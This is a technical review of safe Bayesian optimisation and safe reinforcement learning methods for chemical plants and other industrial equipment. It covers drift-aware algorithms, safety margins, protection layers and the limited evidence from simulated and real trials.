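The original SafeOpt never widens its bands or withdraws a certificate, which is a mistake if the plant changes. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to plants that drift, in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. Its kernel treats readings as less closely related the further apart they are in time or in setting. If the time scale is 80 days, a value from the paper, and the model's standard deviation before any readings is 5 °C, even a noise-free reading leaves a standard deviation of 1.2 °C at the same setting 20 days later.

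TVSafeOpt also needs a bound $L_t$ on how much the response can change in one time step. It widens each old band by this amount on both sides before combining it with the new one. It then certifies a setting $x'$ only if some previously certified setting $x$ satisfies

$$\overline c_t(x)+L_x\|x-x'\|+L_t\le\tau ,$$

where $\overline c_t$ is the highest plausible cost and $L_x$ is the bound on the slope. The certified set can therefore shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops, so a plant would need a shutdown procedure or another controller to take over.

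An action that is safe at the start can later become unsafe. In one simulation, the safe region moved back and forth, so the starting point was outside it at step 30 and inside it again at step 100. SafeOpt treated the point as safe throughout, while TVSafeOpt allowed for the possibility that it was unsafe.

The theorem covers the noise-free response, so the only parts of the back-off it accounts for are drift and uncertainty about the mean. Operators have to add the parts for scatter, overshoot and sensor error.

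Li and colleagues then simulated a station with three gas compressors, whose demand, operating conditions and wear changed over more than 80 days. Each day the algorithm chose the flow through each compressor to minimize power use. TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe choices than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and regret was 74.9% higher.

TVSafeOpt certified some unsafe choices, although its theorem guarantees that, with high probability, it certifies none. A likely reason is that the experiments did not use the two rate bounds, $L_x$ and $L_t$. The paper lists kernel settings for the experiments but no values for the bounds, and its appendix describes a version of the algorithm that omits them because they are hard to estimate.

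*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that when the reward keeps drifting, regret generally has to grow in proportion to time. The useful question is then how the average loss per round depends on the rate of drift.

The reactor shows why the same is true of a drifting limit. The combined allowance for drift and uncertainty about the mean is smallest, at 1.5 °C, when the learner uses the last 20 readings, and including older readings makes it larger. If each 5 °C is worth 0.2 in daily profit, this allowance costs 0.06 a day for as long as the drift continues. Doubling the drift rate raises the smallest allowance only to 1.9 °C, because the learner can use a shorter window of about 13 readings.

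A medical paper, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), presents a variant of SafeOpt that gives older calibration data less weight when patients' characteristics drift gradually. The method also alternates between trying new treatments and giving standard care, and adds the standard-care results to the calibration data. A plant could similarly return to its usual recipe at regular intervals to keep its calibration data current. However, the method aims for a chosen rate of violations, so it would not suit a limit that the plant must never violate.

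### Why pressure needs its own margin

If the flow through a compressor falls too low for the pressure it has to produce, gas surges back through the machine. Surge can develop within seconds, whereas a large reactor may take many minutes to heat up. A learner that chooses the flows once a day cannot react in time, so a separate fast controller has to open a valve that recycles gas and keeps the flow up.

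The limit also changes with operating conditions. A compressor's head is the energy it adds to each kilogram of gas. In the formulas that Li and colleagues use, the lowest safe flow is 116.5 kg/s at a head of 120,000 J/kg and 121 kg/s at 130,000 J/kg. A steady flow of 118 kg/s would therefore become unsafe if the head rose from the lower value to the higher one.

A common straight-line approximation puts the first of these limits at 113.5 kg/s. This would allow a flow of 115 kg/s, which is already in surge. An allowance for scatter would not reveal the error, because the error is in the formula for the limit.

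Pressure often depends on temperature. In a closed vessel of boiling water, the pressure is 8.9 bar at 175 °C, 10.0 bar at 180 °C and 11.2 bar at 185 °C, so backing off 4.6 °C from 180 °C also lowers the pressure by about 1 bar. Pressure rises faster as the water gets hotter, so even if temperatures are normally distributed, a rise in temperature changes the pressure more than an equally large drop does. But a blocked outlet can raise the pressure without any change in temperature, so a temperature limit cannot replace a pressure limit.

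The consequences of a breach also matter. Slightly exceeding a pressure limit can open a relief valve, stop production and release the vessel's contents. That justifies allowing a smaller chance of a breach per run than for a temperature limit that only protects a catalyst.

### Tightened limits in reinforcement learning

Process researchers have used back-offs in reinforcement learning for several years. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens the limits given to the learner and adjusts this back-off until all the limits hold together with a chosen probability, a requirement called a joint chance constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes related methods that tune the back-off using the observed distribution of violations, or derive it from a Gaussian process's variance so that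 the limit tightens where data are scarce.

Counting violations over whole simulated runs has an advantage over adding up separate allowances, because each run already combines scatter and overshoot. Several thousand simulated runs also take little computation, so the designers can check a 1-in-1,000 target. But the resulting back-off covers sensor error and drift only if the simulator includes them.

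Recent work makes the margin adjustable. Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia's method, described in TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, simulates each action the learner proposes and substitutes one from a cautious backup controller if it predicts a violation. A safety parameter makes this test stricter when uncertainty is high and looser when it is low, which avoids unnecessary interventions.

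A fixed percentage is simpler but harder to justify, because the same percentage can be generous on one plant and much too small on another. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained controller is safe enough to use, and otherwise falls back on a conventional controller with limits tightened by 15%. For a paper machine whose moisture must stay within 1.5% of its target, this would mean keeping it within about 1.3%. For the reactor, 15% of the 10 °C safety gap is 1.5 °C, only one standard deviation of scatter, so about one run in six would exceed the limit.

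*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) penalises violations instead of using back-offs, and lets the agent adjust only the numbers in an existing recipe. Its simulated polymerisation reactor has limits on both its temperature and its adiabatic temperature, which is the temperature it would reach if cooling stopped and the remaining raw material reacted. The second limit is useful because a cool reactor can still contain enough unreacted material to overheat later.

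### Alarms, trips and relief valves

A learner's back-off is only the first of several layers of protection. Process plants normally arrange them in order:

1. The control system keeps the process in its normal range. A learner that chooses setpoints belongs to this layer.
2. An alarm tells an operator to act. It helps only if there is enough time to respond.
3. A trip shuts off the feed or heat automatically, ideally using its own sensor, logic and valve.
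4. A relief valve or bursting disc releases pressure mechanically.

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for trips in the process industries, a plant may not credit its first layer, the ordinary control system, with reducing a risk by more than a factor of ten. The same limit applies to a learner with $\delta=0.1\%$, because $\delta$ is a probability under the model's assumptions and does not include the chance of a stuck valve, a software fault or a broken thermometer.

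If the learner's thermometer starts to read 15 °C low, more readings will narrow the confidence band around the wrong temperature, and the learner will certify settings that are too hot. A trip that uses the same thermometer will fail at the same time, so giving the trip its own thermometer matters more here than choosing a smaller $\delta$.

The reactor still needs the back-off even with the trip. IEC 61511 rates trips by how often they fail when needed, and a trip at the second of its four levels fails between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. If the reactor's limit of 180 °C is its trip point, a 1-in-1,000 chance per run of exceeding it means the trip would be needed an expected 0.5 times in 500 runs. It would be needed and fail an expected 0.005 times at most. With a 5% chance per run, both numbers would be 50 times as high. At one run a day, the trip would also be needed about 18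 times a year, while the standard's usual calculation assumes no more than once a year.

The American pressure vessel code generally requires a relief valve to open at or below the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, and lets the pressure rise about 10% above that while a single valve discharges. But engineers size the valve for particular accidents, and it may not be enough in others. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida lost its cooling, and the resulting runaway reaction caused an explosion that killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the cooling system had no backup and that the relief system could not handle the pressure of a runaway reaction.

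A learner could create a similar mismatch by finding a more profitable setting with a higher concentration of reactants than the relief valve's designers considered. The mean temperature and pressure might stay within their limits until the cooling failed. The operators should therefore restrict the learner to settings that the relief calculations already cover. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator OSHA requires plants handling highly hazardous chemicals to document safe limits and review process changes before making them.

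Jang and colleagues likewise present their statistical test as an additional check that should not replace certification in regulated industries. In their simulations, 4.4% of the controllers the test approved were unsafe. When operating conditions differed by 30% from those assumed, the figure rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%.

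## What has happened when these methods were tried on industrial processes?

Chemical engineers often test optimisers on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated plant that turns two raw materials, A and B, into two useful products and a by-product, G. Lee and del Rio Chanona (2025) used it to compare four methods in *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering*. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a safe search guided by a statistical model such as a Gaussian process. Two of the methods were SafeOpt and GoOSE. The third searched within a trust region, a small area around the present settings that grows or shrinks as results come in. The fourth, StableOpt, looks for settings that still perform well under the worst small disturbance.

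The comparison found strengths and weaknesses in all four. SafeOpt and GoOSE need a grid of settings, which is awkward for a continuous plant. Lee and del Rio Chanona also note that neither these two nor StableOpt can handle several safety limits, so they added enhancements of their own. (Later versions of SafeOpt do track each limit separately.)

The benchmark is a weak test of physical safety. The version in *ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) limits by-product G to 8% of the mixture and unreacted A to 12%. The reactor's temperature is one of the settings the optimiser adjusts, and it has no safety limit. Good results on this benchmark are therefore evidence about product quality, but provide little evidence about trips or relief valves.

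### Two simulated plants that broke their limits

Korkmaz, Zagórowska and Mercangöz (2022), in *Safe Optimization of an Industrial Refrigeration Process*, simulated five compressors in a plant that freezes fish. The learner divided the cooling load among the compressors to save electricity, while keeping their total power at or below 1,580 kW, 80% of the maximum. It was given three safe loads for each compressor at the start. The compressors take about 200 seconds to settle, so it chose how to divide the load every 250 seconds.

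To check the limit, the learner added up the highest plausible power of all five compressors, with a multiplier based on published theorems. It was optimistic, giving a bonus for uncertainty, only when demand had stayed the same for two readings and the plant could meet that demand to within 10 kW. Operators may find this easier to accept than experiments during busy periods.

The main test used the cooling demand from a Saturday, Sunday and Monday in the fishing season. The learner kept within the power limit and performed almost as well as an optimiser that knew the true power curves. It supplied less cooling than requested only when meeting the request would have exceeded the limit or required a compressor to run below its minimum load.

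Korkmaz and colleagues then requested a high load early, before the learner had tried intermediate ones, and total power went over the limit. The learner cut power only after the compressors had settled and new readings had corrected its model. At high loads, some of the true power curves had been outside the model's uncertainty bands from the start. In the main test, the learner stayed within the limit partly because demand rose slowly enough for it to correct the bands before relying on them.

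The researchers suggest keeping each move close to loads the learner has already tried. A trust region does this, and Petsagkourakis and colleagues had tested one on a simulated photobioreactor where cyanobacteria make a blue pigment. For each ten-day batch, the optimiser chose twelve numbers, the light and the nitrate feed for each of six stages. The pigment had to stay at or below 1.1% of the biomass and nitrate at or below 800 mg per litre, each with at least 90% probability. By Cantelli's inequality, this requires a margin of three standard deviations.

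Their method combines a simulator with real batches. One Gaussian process imitates the simulator, which the learner can run as often as it likes, and a second learns how the plant differs from it. The simulator in this test was wrong in an important way, because it left out the fact that too much light slows growth. The researchers compared the full method with three reduced versions:

| Version | Violations | Progress |
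|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fewest | Fast |
| Limits held only in expectation | More | Slower, because each violation sent the learner back to its previous settings |
| No trust region | Frequent, some of them large | Fast at first, probably helped by breaking the limits |
| No simulator | Far fewer than the two versions above | Much slower |

The result in the second row is expected, because if the best recipe lies exactly on a limit and the limit holds only on average, about half of all batches will exceed it. In the third row, the learner kept its margin, but the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were too small far from its data.

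Even the full method sometimes violated the constraints, as a 90% target allows. It also needed 13 batches that stayed within the limits before it could start. Running those batches in a single real reactor would take 130 days.

### Letting a feedback controller hold the limit

The learners above had to find out which settings break a limit. Many plants already have controllers that can hold a quantity at a chosen value without this information. A temperature controller, for example, compares the measured temperature with its setpoint and adjusts a valve until the two match. ECCBO (Bayesian optimisation with embedded constraint control) gives the limit to such a controller and lets the learner choose only the setpoint.

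Krishnamoorthy came to this idea after a 2023 study with Francis Doyle on real-time optimisation, the regular adjustment of a running plant's setpoints. Without a model of the plant, they tried two methods on the Williams-Otto reactor. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation often chose setpoints far beyond the limits, and the plant stayed there until the next update. Their safe method, which used a penalty that rises steeply near a limit, avoided such setpoints. But Krishnamoorthy points out that it needed a separate, carefully calibrated model for every limit.

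For the reactor with a limit of 350 °C, SafeOpt would choose a feed rate and predict the temperature. ECCBO would choose a temperature, say 345 °C, and the controller would adjust the feed rate until the thermometer read 345 °C. ECCBO therefore needs a model of profit but not of temperature. Its profit estimates can be arbitrarily optimistic, because it may not request more than 350 °C and so cannot choose an unsafe setpoint.

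Krishnamoorthy proves that this method never violates the constraint as long as the controller always reaches its setpoint, whatever rule chooses the setpoints and however poor the Gaussian process is. The proof takes only a few lines because the allowed range excludes every setpoint beyond the limit. The hard part is ensuring that the controller always reaches its setpoint.

In the Williams-Otto simulation, one controller adjusted the temperature to hold G between 7% and 8%, and another adjusted the feed of B to hold A between 7% and 12%. After ten hours the feed of A jumped from 1 to 1.9 kg per second, and the learner found the new best setpoint for A, exactly at the 12% limit. After 25 hours the feed fell back, and the learner returned to the earlier optimum in one step because it had kept the data from the original conditions.

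No setpoint exceeded a limit, but the concentration of A rose above 12% for a while after the first jump. The theorem applies only once the process has settled, so it did not rule this out.

A controller also corrects for drift. If the cooling surface fouls, the controller reduces the feed without waiting for the learner. In the earlier back-off example with 20 readings, a controller would remove the 1.0 °C allowed for uncertainty about the mean and the 0.5 °C allowed for drift. The other 6.6 °C, for scatter, overshoot and sensor error, would remain, although a good controller should also reduce the scatter.

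The method depends on conditions that many temperature and pressure loops meet, but it fails in several situations:

- **Late measurements.** If a laboratory reports the concentration hours later, the controller has nothing to act on in the meantime.
- **No room left to adjust.** Once a cooling valve is fully open, the controller cannot hold the temperature down any further by cooling.
- **No time to correct.** A compressor surge or a runaway reaction can develop faster than the controller can respond.
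- **Changing direction.** If more feed heats the reactor in one range and cools it in another, the controller may push the wrong way.

A plant may also have more limits than adjustable settings. Krishnamoorthy handles this by letting several controllers share one setting, with a selector that passes on the highest or lowest of their commands.

ECCBO seems the better choice when a feedback loop already enforces the limit well. A pessimistic learner would need many trials to discover what the controller can correct within minutes. Pessimistic methods are still useful where no such loop is possible, for example when the limited quantity is known only at the end of a batch.

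### Trials on two accelerators

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tuned real machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. An accelerator is protected much like a chemical plant. If a signal passes its limit, an interlock stops the beam, just as a trip shuts down a reactor.

On the institute's proton accelerator, the learner adjusted magnets to reduce the number of particles lost from the beam. It had to stay within 224 limits, mostly on electrical currents and temperatures. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the researchers used the warning level as the limit.

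The learner alternated between exploring a small ball around its best setting and searching along a line in the most promising direction. It usually chose the certified setting with the highest optimistic reward. If a setting outside the certified set looked even better, the learner could instead measure the certified setting nearest to it. In the step-limited version, no move could exceed 10% of the allowed range.

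The first trial used five magnets, a weak beam and deliberately poor starting settings. The researchers kept the learner 10% below each limit. A simple search method called Nelder-Mead triggered the interlock at step 12, and a version of the learner without the safety test triggered it at step 19. The safe versions did not trigger it, and the step-limited one reduced losses fastest.

The second trial used 16 magnets at full production current. It ran with an earlier configuration that had no safety margin and combined all 224 limits into a single constraint, based on whichever signal was closest to its limit. The step-limited learner completed two runs without an interruption. A third run, with a safe variant that adjusted one magnet at a time, triggered the interlock after 110 steps.

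Kirschner and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the violations. The maximum of 224 signals can change abruptly when a different signal becomes the largest, and a smooth model fits such a curve badly. Alternatively, noise may have pushed a signal over its limit while its mean was just below. The remedy for noise is a back-off, a safety margin that keeps the mean further below the limit.

Across the trials, the step-limited learner kept losses as low as human operators do, or lower. Its small steps also saved time, because the accelerator's own controllers took longer to stabilise the beam after a large change. In the first trial, a version without the step limit therefore took about 1.5 times as long. A large reactor may behave the same way, because it too has to settle before a reading is useful.

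The institute's other machine, SwissFEL, produces X-ray pulses. The learner adjusted target positions for its beam (10 according to the text, 24 according to a figure caption) under a single limit that combined 16 loss signals. All the methods reached a similar intensity, but the step-limited version kept it steadier along the way. The researchers observed no beam losses, so this trial hardly tested the safety rule.

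### A machine that straightens saw blades

*Safe contextual Bayesian optimization integrated in industrial control for self-learning machines* (De Blasi, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) describes a safe learner installed in the control unit of a machine that presses saw blades into shape. Before each cycle of 15 to 25 minutes, the learner measured the blade's tension and chose four limits for the force of the press. The safety threshold was set at the point where the machine could no longer correct the blade's shape.

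The learner used a fixed multiplier of 3. If it could not certify any settings, or took too long to decide, the machine used default settings so gentle that they hardly affected even thin steel. The number of cycles needed to finish a blade fell as the learner gained experience:

| Blade thickness | First blade | Second blade | Last blade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 mm | 23 | 10 | 4 (eighth) |
| 1.0 mm | 31 | 2 | 2 (second) |
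| 1.2 mm | 45 | 6 | 2 (eighth) |

The machine straightened 18 blades in 206 cycles, and De Blasi and colleagues report no material costs from the learning. However, they do not compare the final settings with an expert's. Much of the improvement reflects a very slow start. The gentle default settings had little effect on thick steel, so the first 1.2 mm blade took between 11 and 19 hours. The two 1.0 mm blades also had nearly the same initial shape, which helps explain the drop from 31 cycles to 2.

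The researchers recommend their method only for fine-tuning in industrial settings. That fits the results, because the learner needed safe defaults for every blade it might receive.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Ramos Garces, De Boi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization*, applied safe Bayesian optimisation to isotope separation. They compared three safe methods with one another in simulation, because the facility did not yet exist. Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, mention a reduction of about 80% in violations from this work, which could be misread as a comparison with unsafe methods.

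The learner chose eight voltages that steer a beam of radioactive particles through a pipe. It could observe only whether the beam arrived or hit something on the way. This pass-or-fail signal does not show when the beam is getting close to the wall, and SafeOpt's guarantee does not apply to it.

Two of the methods learned directly from these passes and failures. After each safe trial, the new method filled in the missing information by recording a simulator's estimate of how far the beam had stayed from the wall. Over 50 runs of 80 trials each, the new method had a median of 2 violations per run, at least 80% fewer than the other two, which had medians of 10 and 11.5. All three needed about 25 trials to reach the target.

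None of the three methods did well if the goal is to guarantee zero violations. Only 16% of the new method's runs had no violations, compared with 2% and 4% for the other two.

The band's width mattered nearly as much as the simulator. In a separate test of the new method, with ten runs for each multiplier, the median number of violations was 8 with a multiplier of 2, 3 with a multiplier of 4, and 2 with a multiplier of 5.5. The researchers then used 5.5 in the main comparison, which may favour the new method somewhat because they had chosen that value for it.

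The main comparison also assumed that the simulator was exactly right about the limits. When Ramos Garces and colleagues gave the simulated beam a very different initial shape from the one assumed in the simulator, the new method's median rose to 10 violations, compared with 9.5 and 12 for the other methods. In the worst quarter of its runs, it had at least 21 violations, more than either alternative. An engineer would need to check the simulator against the plant before relying on it for safety.

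Researchers have since used Bayesian optimisation to tune real isotope separators in Belgium and at CERN, cutting beamline tuning from hours to about 30 minutes. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't measure how many constraint violations the method avoided.

### Asking an expert to choose the risk

Stricker and colleagues' own method lets an expert choose each experiment. They tested it on a simulated two-week culture of hamster cells that produce a protein drug. The algorithm generates recipes that trade off predicted yield, uncertainty, sensitivity to small errors in the settings and the probability of reaching 80% purity. The expert sets a minimum for each and picks from the recipes that meet them all.

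In the worked example, the expert accepted a 60% chance of sufficient purity at first and required 90% after six rounds. If the model's probabilities were right and all five recipes in the first batch were at the 60% minimum, two would fail on average. The campaign also began with ten recipes spread across the whole range, without any safety check.

Stricker and colleagues distinguish between constrained optimisation, which must end with an acceptable recipe, and safe optimisation, in which every trial must be acceptable. Their method does constrained optimisation, which suits early drug development, where an impure batch wastes two weeks and some materials. A pressure limit would need a different method, because no trial could be allowed to exceed it.

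The gain from human judgement is still uncertain. The researchers simulated four kinds of expert, five times each. The simulated expert that always knew which recipe on offer was best achieved the highest yield, but no real expert has that knowledge.

### What the trials rarely measure

None of these process studies used a working chemical plant, and reports of plant trials from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest are the trials on accelerators and the saw-blade machine. The race car that SOOPER controlled was also real, but it has little in common with a reactor.

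The tests were mostly short, and few of them changed the plant while the learner was running:

| System | Ran on | Length of the test | What changed | Violations by the safe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Simulation | Demand from three days | Cooling demand | None, until demand jumped early |
| Williams-Otto reactor with ECCBO | Simulation | Just over a day | Feed of A, twice | One, after the first jump |
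| Photobioreactor | Simulation | A series of ten-day batches | Random noise only | Some |
| Isotope separator | Simulation | 80 trials, repeated 50 times | Random noise only | At least one in 84% of runs |
| Proton accelerator | Equipment | Three safe runs at full current | Nothing on purpose | One interlock |
| Saw blades | Equipment | 206 cycles | Shape and thickness of the blades | None reported |

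These numbers are far too small to check a failure probability. Since $\delta$ applies once per campaign, researchers would need about 300 campaigns without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% fail.

Long runs are easier to find in artificial tests. De Blasi and colleagues ran their learner for 10,000 rounds on each of several mathematical functions without a safety violation, but those functions did not change over time. To save computing time, the learner discards readings that closely resemble others, whatever their age, so on a worn machine it could keep an old reading and discard a newer one. The compressor simulation with TVSafeOpt is one of the few tests of slow drift.

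Sudden changes are just as rare in these tests. Two that researchers did include, the early jump in cooling demand and the jump in the reactor's feed, were ordinary events, yet each pushed a plant over a limit that the same method had otherwise kept. None of the trials included a stuck valve, a thermometer that starts to read low or a loss of cooling.

Such tests would be easy to run on simulated plants, where researchers could introduce a fault at a random time in each of several hundred runs and count how many end in a violation. Shared test problems would also let them compare methods on the same faults. Stenger and colleagues have started TuneControl, a small public collection of controller-tuning tasks that other researchers can add to.
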